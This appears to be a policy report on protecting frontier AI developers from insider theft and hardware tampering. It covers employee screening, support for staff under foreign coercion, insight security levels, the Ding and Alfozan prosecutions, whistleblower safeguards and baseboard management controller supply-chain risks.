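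The screening looks for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, including China, and nationality alone does not bar anyone. eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* lists contacts such as regular travel to the country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business ties, a home there, a salary from it, and continued allegiance to it. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request.

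Copying this test word for word would be a mistake. For the most restricted countries, the section presumes that an employee who has continuing contact with their nationals is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. A weekly call to a mother in China counts as such contact, so nearly every researcher who grew up in China would fail, and the test would in effect be a nationality test. A version for AI developers should separate ordinary family contact from contact with officials, and treat family contact as a reason to offer advice.

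The proposal would make checks stricter for more sensitive jobs. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. Those who use unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who can move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face vetting close to that for a government clearance. These levels resemble those in the SL5 draft, but most employees would answer far fewer questions.

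California law complicates the deeper reviews. If an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate, the candidate can ask for the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the company would have to show the candidate its counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. The idea has some official backing, since a presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter to Anthropic lists help with vetting among the things agencies may offer AI companies.

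Their argument is easier to check than Gladstone's because it relies on published rules and named research. They show that other industries use these methods, but not that the methods catch people under pressure. Their warning that harsh rules will drive researchers abroad is also a prediction, though a plausible one because China is recruiting them.

Both sides would ask about relatives and travel, and both want to keep hiring foreigners. They disagree mainly about how many people should face in-depth checks, and whether the employer should then read those people's messages.

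### One researcher under each approach

Suppose a researcher named Mei is a Chinese citizen on a work visa who improves training methods at a developer in San Francisco. She uses unreleased models but cannot copy their weights. Her parents live in Chengdu, in a flat she partly owns. She calls them every week and visits once a year.

| Approach | On a work visa | With a green card | If officials threaten her parents |
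|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export rule | The company needs a licence before showing her technology controlled for China | No licence needed | The rule offers her nothing |
| A ban on Chinese citizens, extended to developers | She cannot do this work | The ban applies until she changes citizenship | She has no secrets to give, but a naturalised colleague might |
| Gladstone's scrutiny | Questions about family and travel, then monitoring of her messages and devices | The same | Monitoring may reveal the threat, or she may hide it better |
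| Khawam and Schnabel's plan | A review of her contacts, a licence where the law requires one, and no weapons-related tests | A review of her contacts | A later review may reveal the threat if she mentions it |

Mei's green card changes her legal position considerably but does nothing to protect her parents. While she is on a visa, Khawam and Schnabel's plan has to take some account of her nationality, because US policy under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. They would exclude her from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers but let her keep using the models.

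None of the four approaches is likely to reveal the threat quickly unless Mei reports it. Her decision depends partly on what she expects to happen to her afterwards, and recent American history gives her reasons to worry.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of technology. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, counts 148 individual defendants. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review found 77 cases, about three-quarters of which had not led to a conviction (cited in AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*). That share would include any cases still open, so it is not a failure rate.

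The department's prosecutions of academics had poor results. By September 2021 it had prosecuted 12 people at academic institutions and convicted four, according to department figures reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). Many of the investigations of researchers concerned what they had told funding agencies. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, of failing to disclose ties to China in grant applications, then dropped every charge in January 2022. Chen called the 371 days in between "a living hell", according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

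The share of defendants of Chinese descent had risen well before the initiative. Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* used names to estimate the ethnicity of defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act. People of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. China may have stolen more in the later period, or investigators may have looked harder at people with Chinese names, and the percentages alone cannot show which.

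There is less evidence about the effect on researchers. In a 2021 survey cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The survey figure doesn't show how many left or stopped reporting problems, and it covers universities rather than AI companies. Pandemic travel restrictions also discouraged Chinese researchers in those years, so any departures would be hard to attribute to the initiative alone.

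Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping cases under the initiative's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also warned that losing the trust of communities that China's government targets could harm national security. From then on, his division would weigh evidence of intent and the connection to national security before bringing cases against academics. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would be less likely to face prosecution.

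Developers could copy that last rule. If an employee leaves a relative off a form and later adds him, the company should thank her and ask why she left him out, because dismissing her would teach her colleagues not to correct their own forms.

### Help for someone under pressure

Mei should know whom to call before anyone threatens her parents. The company can name two people outside her management, and pay for an independent lawyer who speaks her language and will talk to her before she decides whether to report a threat. It can promise that her manager and team will not learn the reason for any change in her work, but it should not promise complete secrecy, because it may need to involve the FBI.

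When an employee reports that foreign officials have threatened her, the company may have to reduce her access for a while, but it should keep paying her and promise in writing that she will not lose her job just for reporting. This protection matters more for staff on visas. A foreign specialist who loses her job in the United States generally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave, and leaving could mean returning to the country whose officials threatened her. The government could remove much of the fear of having to leave by letting people who report coercion in good faith stay while it investigates.

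Investigators should begin by treating an employee who reports being threatened as a possible victim. If she has already handed something over, only prosecutors can offer leniency, and a published policy that favours people who come forward early would make employees in her position more likely to report. The FBI should advise her on how to answer the people threatening her, because a company that tries to manage those conversations itself could endanger her family or ruin an investigation.

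Limits on access protect staff as well as secrets. If copying a model's weights requires two people's approval, an employee who is being coerced can truthfully say that she cannot do it alone. This helps less with training methods, which she may know by heart.

Before a Chinese employee visits her parents in China, the company can lend her a phone and laptop with no work files and suspend her remote access until she returns. She can leave her travel dates with someone who will raise the alarm if she does not come back. She should also know that the American embassy can do little for a Chinese citizen in China. Paying for her parents to visit California, or to meet her in a third country, would cost a developer almost nothing and avoid the riskiest trips. The same advice and loan devices should be available to anyone travelling to a high-risk country, so that asking for them does not single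 out Chinese staff.

The United States has no good way to protect Mei's parents while they remain in China. It can prosecute people who threaten her on American soil, as in the Fox Hunt case, and it can help relatives who manage to leave. A public protest might help her parents or make their situation worse, so officials should ask Mei before making one.

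## Detecting insiders and investigating theft

Screening and support will reduce the number of employees who steal, but many insiders only decide to steal after years in the job. A developer therefore has to limit what one person can take, detect thefts, and keep evidence that a court will accept. It can do much of this alone, but it needs the state's help when the evidence is in somebody's home, a private online account or another country.

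### The company's own programme

An insider-threat programme should start by limiting each employee's access to what the job requires, so that an engineer who works on billing cannot read the training code. These limits can be hard to introduce because AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work openly, and because it goes faster when anyone can look up how a colleague solved a problem.

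Compartmentalisation divides a secret between teams so that few people know all of it. One team might know how the company chooses its training data, while another knows how it keeps a long training run stable. A spy in either team learns only part of the method. The drawback is that a researcher who could have solved the other team's problem may never hear about it.

The two-person rule for critical actions, such as copying model weights, works only if the second person understands the request and feels free to refuse it. A reviewer who approves forty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

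The company also logs who opens, copies and prints sensitive files, and keeps the logs where those employees cannot change them. Software can compare an employee's behaviour with her past behaviour and with her colleagues', and flag it if she suddenly starts opening another team's documents. Because so few employees are spies, nearly all flags will have an innocent explanation.

Companies need to take particular care when employees leave. California does not enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor, so a researcher can take everything she remembers to a rival, although she still may not disclose trade secrets. Disputes about files are common. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over departing staff, and xAI's lawsuit against an engineer who went to OpenAI. When someone resigns, the company should check what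 she has downloaded recently, end her access to sensitive projects, collect her devices and tell her in writing what remains confidential.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

A developer can keep model weights on guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it cannot lock down what researchers know in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks: its size, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is fairly hard to steal, but a casual conversation at a party could have revealed the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

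One list of 44 ways to steal insights takes 38 from RAND's earlier work on stealing model weights. The six additions include getting an employee to reveal information in conversation, reading her screen over her shoulder, and carrying out surveillance inside the building. A hidden microphone is at most one step towards stealing weights, but it can pick up a training method in a single meeting.

An internal AI assistant that can search all of a company's code may also reveal one team's secrets to someone on another team who isn't allowed to open the files. Access rules therefore have to cover the assistant's answers as well as the files.

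The report sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for model weights. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it and the measures for protecting weights at the same level.

| Level | Main additions for know-how | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private copies of AI tools for internal tests; software that watches for intruders | Hardly any |
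| ISL2 | Access by role; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures; security training; protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names and membership lists; labelled documents; no personal devices or removable storage for AI research; monitoring of unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Two-person or team access to the most sensitive insights; encryption between compartments; compulsory holidays and job rotation; reporting of relationships; checks on leaving secure areas | Changes how the company operates |
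| ISL5 | Staff with government clearances or an equivalent; nobody in two top compartments; no remote work on insights; travel restrictions; living quarters on site | Severe, with no exceptions for urgent work |

Compulsory holidays help detect insiders because someone hiding something often has to be at work to keep it hidden, and a stand-in may notice what is wrong. Another ISL4 measure, the canary trap, gives each person slightly different false details, so that investigators can trace a leaked version to whoever received it. Neither needs a special building, and a developer at ISL3 could adopt both early.

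Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers can probably start on the first three levels now but may need government help with the top two. They based the levels on the judgement of 20 experts, not on tests. Only one of the 20 had AI research listed as an area of expertise, so the estimates of how much the rules would burden researchers deserve some caution. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption.

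### From a warning to sanctions

Governments can help prevent theft by telling employees how spies try to recruit them. In an FBI video described by the law firm Steptoe on Mondaq, Roman Rozhavsky, the bureau's counterintelligence head, says recruiters now often work online, using AI-generated personas and what appear to be consulting firms. He says they first pay for a harmless research paper and later ask for confidential material. An employee who knows this may report the first request, before she has done anything wrong.

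Developers already run similar training. According to Mint, OpenAI has told staff about a spy who brought a child to a playground to befriend an employee there. OpenAI also tells staff to wipe whiteboards and not to wear its logo outside the office. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. The FBI can make this training more useful by describing the approaches it is seeing now, and classified briefings can cover the few cases with a named target.

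Next, the company needs someone to call with its suspicions. An FBI agent whom the security chief already knows can tell her whether a suspicion matches anything the bureau has seen, even before she is sure that anything is wrong. Employees can take their own suspicions to the contacts outside their management who also help staff under pressure.

If the suspicion looks serious, the company preserves the evidence by copying logs and camera footage before the systems delete them, setting the suspect's work laptop aside without looking through it, and recording everyone who handles the laptop. An American company can generally search its own equipment under its own policies, but if it searches because the FBI asked it to, a court may treat this as a government search that needed a warrant.

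The FBI can then get warrants to search the suspect's home, phone and private accounts, and obtain his bank and travel records. Agents may want to leave him in his job for a while to learn whom he reports to. The company can agree and quietly move him away from anything valuable. Waiting usually produces a stronger case, but a suspect who flies to a country without an extradition treaty may never stand trial, so agents often time the arrest around his travel plans.

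A conviction punishes the employee but does not recover the stolen know-how. Sanctions can punish the foreign companies that received it by cutting them off from American banks and suppliers. Mondaq notes that by March 2026 the Treasury had announced the first sanctions under a 2022 law on the theft of American intellectual property. Sanctions are quicker than a prosecution but easier to misuse, because officials do not have to convince a jury. They also have little effect on a company that does no business with American firms.

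### When to call the FBI

If an employee emails herself a presentation to finish at home, the company should remind her of the rules rather than call the FBI. It should call the FBI promptly if someone appears to have taken sensitive material deliberately and there is also a hidden device, contact with a foreign government or company, a plan to leave the country, or evidence the company cannot obtain itself. It should normally call before questioning the suspect, who might otherwise delete files or leave.

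A company that reports a theft to the authorities gives up control of the case. Prosecutors decide whether and when to bring charges, and the company cannot withdraw the case if the publicity hurts it. The company also gives up some secrecy, because prosecutors have to show at trial that the stolen information was secret and valuable. The defence's lawyers and experts get to examine the information, and jurors may see parts of it. The judge can keep it out of the public record, but it is harder to keep embarrassing facts about the company's own security out of the news. If the company is about to sell shares to the public, those facts may hurt it more than the theft did.

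Some developers will hesitate to let federal agents look through their systems after watching the Pentagon use its power against Anthropic. A written agreement made in advance could help by setting out what the FBI may copy and which other agencies may see it, and by barring the FBI from using it in contract disputes.

A company can also sue an ex-employee in a civil court, which can order them to return files and pay damages. The company has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. But it has to pay its own investigators, and suing reveals to the ex-employee that the company knows about the theft. A lawsuit can go ahead alongside a criminal case, although a judge may pause it until the criminal trial is over.

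### What prosecutors have to prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the two main American offences, both of which cover only trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. This gives companies another reason to restrict access. If thousands of employees could open a document that few of them needed, a defence lawyer can argue that the company did not take reasonable measures to protect it.

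Prosecutors can also use laws that do not require a trade secret at all.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term per count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | The person knowingly took a trade secret, meant to benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner | 10 years | Linwei Ding, convicted |
| Economic espionage | The person knowingly took a trade secret and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls | 15 years | Linwei Ding, convictions overturned |
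| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent | The person agreed to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General | 10 years | Ahmad Abouammo of Twitter, convicted |
| Intercepting oral communications | The person deliberately recorded a private conversation with a device, or tried to, without the consent of anyone taking part | 5 years | Abdulrahman Alfozan, awaiting trial |

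An employee who steals for a private start-up abroad has committed trade-secret theft. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors also have to link his intentions to a foreign state, and the evidence for that may be in a country that won't cooperate. Prosecutors do not always bring the espionage charge. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges of trade-secret theft, conspiracy and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage, against three engineers accused of taking data from Google and other firms and sending some of it to Iran.

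British law makes part of this easier. Under the National Security Act 2023, taking a trade secret for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison, and it is enough that the person ought reasonably to have known that he was acting for one. Information also counts as a trade secret if its owner would be expected to protect it, even if the owner did not. A company's carelessness therefore does less damage to a British prosecution. However, the lower standard for knowledge means that a court could also convict someone whom a foreign intelligence service deceived.

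### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent US resident in 2021. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They contained designs and methods for building a machine that trains models, but no model weights.

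The size of the theft depends on what you count. The first indictment described more than 500 files, a later one described more than 1,000, and the trial concerned more than 2,000 pages.

During the same period he was looking for work in China. Prosecutors said that a start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. He didn't tell Google about either, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used his identification card to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China.

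According to the March 2024 indictment, Google noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had made a separate upload from China. When a company investigator questioned him, he said he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched its logs and found the other uploads, 19 months after the first one.

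Google's logs held all the evidence it needed once somebody knew whose to search, but they did not trigger an alarm that anyone acted on. The company's interview with Ding may also have done some harm. NDTV Profit reports that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, which would be after it had questioned him.

The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced four counts of trade-secret theft against Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors expanded the case in February 2025, and in January 2026 a jury found him guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Rozhavsky called the verdict the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges", quoted in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing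 AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

That conviction no longer stands. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. He ruled that a rational jury could not have found that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, after the uploads. He wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", but a plan made after a theft does not prove what the thief intended at the time.

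On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison for the trade-secret thefts. He called them a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and went above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, and more than $189,000 in restitution. For comparison, Abouammo got 42 months for passing information about Twitter users to Saudi Arabia. A year in prison may deter an engineer with a comfortable life in California, but probably not someone to whom a foreign company has promised a fortune.

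In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI's product team as an engineer in July 2025. The government has charged him only with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has found him guilty of anything.

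| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | He records dozens of meetings over three weeks | Alleged by prosecutors in November |
| About 28 September | He hides a recorder in an executive conference room | Alleged in the complaint |
| About 30 September | OpenAI staff find the recorder behind a television | Reported in the complaint |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI dismisses him | Confirmed |
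| 13 October | He appears in court and the Justice Department announces the charge | Confirmed |
| 19 October | Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refuses bail | Court decision |
| 6 November | He pleads not guilty | Confirmed |
| 24 November | Tse orders his release on a $1 million bond | Court decision |
| 20 January 2027 | Trial begins, unless the defence wins a delay | Scheduled |

According to the complaint, described in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), security cameras showed Alfozan near the room many times, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there. Investigators also say someone asked a chatbot that week about building and hiding such a device, using an account associated with his wife. Mesazhi's *SHBA, arrestohet një shtetas saudit nën dyshimin se vendosi pajisje regjistrimi* adds that, according to the complaint, security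 staff later found a second recorder in his bag. OpenAI said it had identified him itself and referred the case to the FBI.

Alfozan was arrested nine days after discovery, which was quick compared with the Ding case, and his travel plans may explain why. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports prosecutors as saying that Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the US. A recording charge also makes a quick arrest easier, because prosecutors don't have to prove why he wanted the recordings. In their October filing, they said his conduct was criminal whether he meant to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both.

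Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also allege that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that a November filing describes more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. If Alfozan did use Codex as alleged, the case fits Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' warning about internal AI tools.

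His lawyers have responded to most of this, describing him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. According to Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, they said his wife had to leave because her work permission had ended, and that he was about to start parental leave and expected to become an American citizen soon. One lawyer also told The National, in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), that a person's birthplace "is not evidence of anything".

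In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But a week later one of them said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, as Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports. Both statements can be true, since an engineer may have such material for his job. Tse was not convinced that Alfozan should stay in jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan must wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in the area. His trial is set for 20 January, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

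A routine check reportedly found the recorder, which supports sweeping meeting rooms. But if the November filing is right, somebody had been recording meetings for weeks before the sweep, not two days, so the sweeps were too far apart or missed something. OpenAI said it had no sign that anyone had taken model weights, source code or customer data, but a microphone in an executive meeting room picks up plans and methods.

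Neither man would have attracted much attention under the deemed-export rule, since both were permanent residents.

### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the discovery, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those who spoke to senior leaders or the board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security.

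They complained mainly that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The volume of code once offered some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which researchers often altered for their own work.

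OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, its shared repository does not contain model weights, and it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

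The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the critics mostly describe how things used to be and OpenAI mostly describes how they are now. The critics are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how much sensitive work has moved. But one recent event supports the critics. The security firm Hacktron AI says its researchers broke into OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026 and reached the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. In October, another security firm said it had got into Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of its models, although Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

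The best-known warning came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, who wrote a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a breach of the company's internal forum that year exposed details of GPT-4. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He later said the memo was one of the reasons, while the company said his security concerns had not led to his departure. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but employees deciding whether to report a weakness will have noticed his dismissal.

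### Monitoring without silencing people

A whistleblower can look a lot like a spy in the logs. She may open documents outside her own project, copy some of them and contact someone outside the company. A programme that treats her as a thief will discourage staff from reporting dangerous models and weak security, including weak protections against theft.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at ISL2, among the first measures against insiders. Their higher levels add confidentiality agreements for each compartment, then reviews of what staff publish, and eventually restrictions on where staff live and travel. Each of these measures makes it harder to speak out, so whistleblower protection must become stronger as they are added.

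The law protects some people who report problems. A 2016 federal law exempts people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected breach of the law. California's frontier AI law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report certain dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An engineer outside those roles who finds that anyone can read the training code has less protection, because poor security may not break any law.

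A company can fill some of this gap itself by letting staff report safety and security concerns to someone outside the security team, and by forbidding its investigators from trying to identify anyone who uses that channel or talks to a regulator. If an investigation of a suspected theft turns up a protected report, a lawyer who is not involved in the case can decide what the investigators may see.

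Monitoring needs similar limits to protect privacy. A company has good reason to record every action on a server that holds model weights, but much less reason to read private messages between colleagues. It should tell staff what it records and how long it keeps it, require a second person's approval before an investigator reads anyone's messages, and log the investigators' own searches. Many employees of AI developers also use their company's chatbot at home. The developer should treat those accounts like any other customer's and not open them on internal suspicion alone.

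Because of these limits, guilty people will sometimes take longer to catch. The Ding case suggests that this delay is tolerable, because Google could have caught Ding from the logs of its own files, without reading anything private. More monitoring would not have helped unless somebody had looked at the results.

### Signs that a programme is failing

The time a company takes to notice a theft is a better measure of its detection than the number of cases, because a company that has caught nobody may have no thieves or may be missing them. For each incident, the company can record when the person first took something, when it noticed, and what led it to notice. Long delays suggest weak detection, as do discoveries that begin with a journalist, a rival or luck.

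Access lists should sometimes get shorter, because if people who change teams keep their old permissions, the compartments will no longer restrict access in practice within a year or two. A manager can check for this by picking a sensitive document and comparing the number of people who can open it with the number who have needed it in the past month. She can check the two-person rule by counting refusals. If nobody has turned down a request all year, the second person is probably approving requests without reviewing them.

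Reports from staff are another measure, because employees who stop making them may think that reporting is pointless or dangerous. The company should also compare the nationalities of the people it investigates with those of the staff who have the same access. If investigators open cases mainly on Chinese or Saudi employees, they are likely to miss insiders of other nationalities, and the employees they single out will be less willing to report an approach by a foreign government.

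## Checking chips and servers for tampering

Even if a developer watches its own staff closely, someone outside the company could alter a server before delivery, when people at a dozen other companies may have handled it. An altered part could help a spy copy model weights, or make a training run fail for no obvious reason. Buyers can do many of the checks themselves, but they cannot see inside most factories. Intelligence agencies also know far more than buyers do about how states tamper with hardware.

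### Where someone could alter the hardware

| Point on the route | What someone could alter | Main check | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The circuit plans, including parts licensed from other firms | Supplier audit and independent design review | A small change among billions of transistors |
| Fabrication | The circuit itself | The factory's production data, and laboratory analysis of sample chips | Altered chips outside the sample |
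| Packaging and board assembly | Added, swapped or counterfeit parts | X-rays and comparison with a trusted board | A part that looks genuine but is not |
| Firmware | The software built into a chip or board | Digital signatures | Flaws in the signed code, or a stolen signing key |
| Transport and storage | Anything in the crate | Numbered seals and custody records | A copied seal or a dishonest carrier |
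| Arrival and repairs | Whole machines and spare parts | Physical inspection and electronic identity checks | Changes made before the chip received its identity |

The manufacturer signs firmware with a secret key, and the chip runs only code whose signature it can verify. This check takes little enough computation to run on every machine at every start. But it proves only that the code came from someone who holds the key, so anyone who steals the key can sign malicious code.

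A custody record lists everyone who held a shipment, with times and seal numbers. It cannot prevent tampering, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look. If a crate of accelerators spent fourteen unexplained hours in a warehouse, the buyer should open that crate before picking others at random, even if its seals are intact.

Inspectors usually compare a board with a trusted reference board. A laboratory can go further and take a chip apart layer by layer, but this destroys the chip and needs equipment few companies own. Neither method helps much if the alteration was already in the design, because the reference board will contain it too. Harris and Harris point out that data centres need a steady supply of replacement parts, so inspections have to continue.

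### The chip that works when the server is off

A baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small computer on a server's main board. It monitors temperature and voltage, and lets staff restart or update the server remotely. CISA (2023) describes it as separate from the server's operating system and able to work even when the server is shut down. Security software running on the server may therefore not notice what the BMC is doing. According to the NSA, Neal Ziring, then technical director of its cybersecurity arm, called BMC firmware "highly privileged" and said that organisations frequently overlook its defences.

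AI servers contain many of these chips. Taipei Times (2024) reports that a 72-accelerator rack built around Nvidia's GB200 chips uses 87 BMCs, up from 12 in earlier racks. Zonebourse's *Aspeed*, a French stock analysis from 2026, counts 81. By either count, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators in such racks would have more than 110,000 BMCs.

About 70% of the world's BMCs come from one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, which designs them and has TSMC make them. That figure covers all servers, so the share in AI data centres may be higher or lower. A foreign intelligence service that secretly altered ASPEED's designs could reach most of the market at once, and a developer that switched server brands might well get the same BMC. The concentration also makes auditing easier, because a government can cover most BMCs by examining a single supplier.

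The firmware also comes from a few suppliers, and attackers have already taken advantage of this. In June 2025 CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's BMC firmware to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* reports that the flaw affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo and could let an attacker take over a machine or damage its main board. AMI had released a fix in March. Eclypsium, the security firm that found the flaw, says in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

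Inspecting boards for tampering would not have found this flaw, because it was a programming mistake. Checking the firmware's signature would not have helped either, because the flawed code was AMI's own. More flaws like this are likely. NVIDIA reports that its security researchers examined another BMC firmware package common in data centres, without access to its source code, and found 18 vulnerabilities, nine of which they built working attacks for. A developer that wants to protect its BMCs should probably start with updates, strong passwords and a separate network for management traffic before paying for X-ray inspections of boards.

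Harris and Harris want an American-made replacement for ASPEED's chips that is simple enough for outsiders to audit. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund its development, and the government would guarantee purchases. Harris and Harris also want server makers to disclose where they get their BMCs. The market is changing a little without government action. Liu (2026), in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join*, reports that ASPEED's rival Nuvoton expects faster growth in BMCs in 2027, with new cloud companies among its customers. But Nuvoton is also Taiwanese, so its growth would reduce dependence on Taiwan less than an American-made chip would.

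ASPEED is also improving its product, and announced in June that its latest range had adopted Caliptra (ASPEED, 2026). Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the protected part of a chip that checks firmware before anything else runs. The company calls the result "unbreachable", a claim that isn't credible for any chip. Outsiders can check an open design for mistakes, but they can't tell from the design whether the factory followed it.

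### What careful buyers have to do

The main American guide for buyers is SP 800-161, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government. Companies can follow it voluntarily. Thiergart and colleagues base the hardware supply chain rules in their SL5 draft directly on it. Under those rules a developer would:

- keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical their products are;
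- assess all of them continuously against the same baseline;
- buy from lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers, and from several suppliers where the market allows;
- require suppliers to impose the same security terms on their subcontractors, and look into companies further up the chain;
- screen the people who work on critical hardware designs;
- inspect critical hardware before first use and at intervals afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

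Much of this depends on bargaining power. A developer that rents computing capacity has no contract with the company that assembles the servers, so it has to write these terms into its lease and rely on the operator to enforce them.

For accelerators, the draft adds that developers should tell chip designers which security features they need before the design is final, because nobody can add them to a finished chip. Before accepting a delivery, developers should test a sample to check that each accelerator keeps the host server out of its protected memory, gives valid proof of its identity and software, and rejects unsigned code. These tests show whether the promised protections work, but they are less likely to reveal an undisclosed extra circuit. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacture could bypass every other protection.

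### How many boards to inspect

The draft does not specify a sample size. As an invented example, suppose a developer receives 10,000 server boards, and a foreign intelligence service has altered 20 of them.

If 20 of 10,000 boards have been altered and inspectors check 500 at random, each altered board has a 95% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the inspectors have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, they would have to inspect about 1,390 boards.

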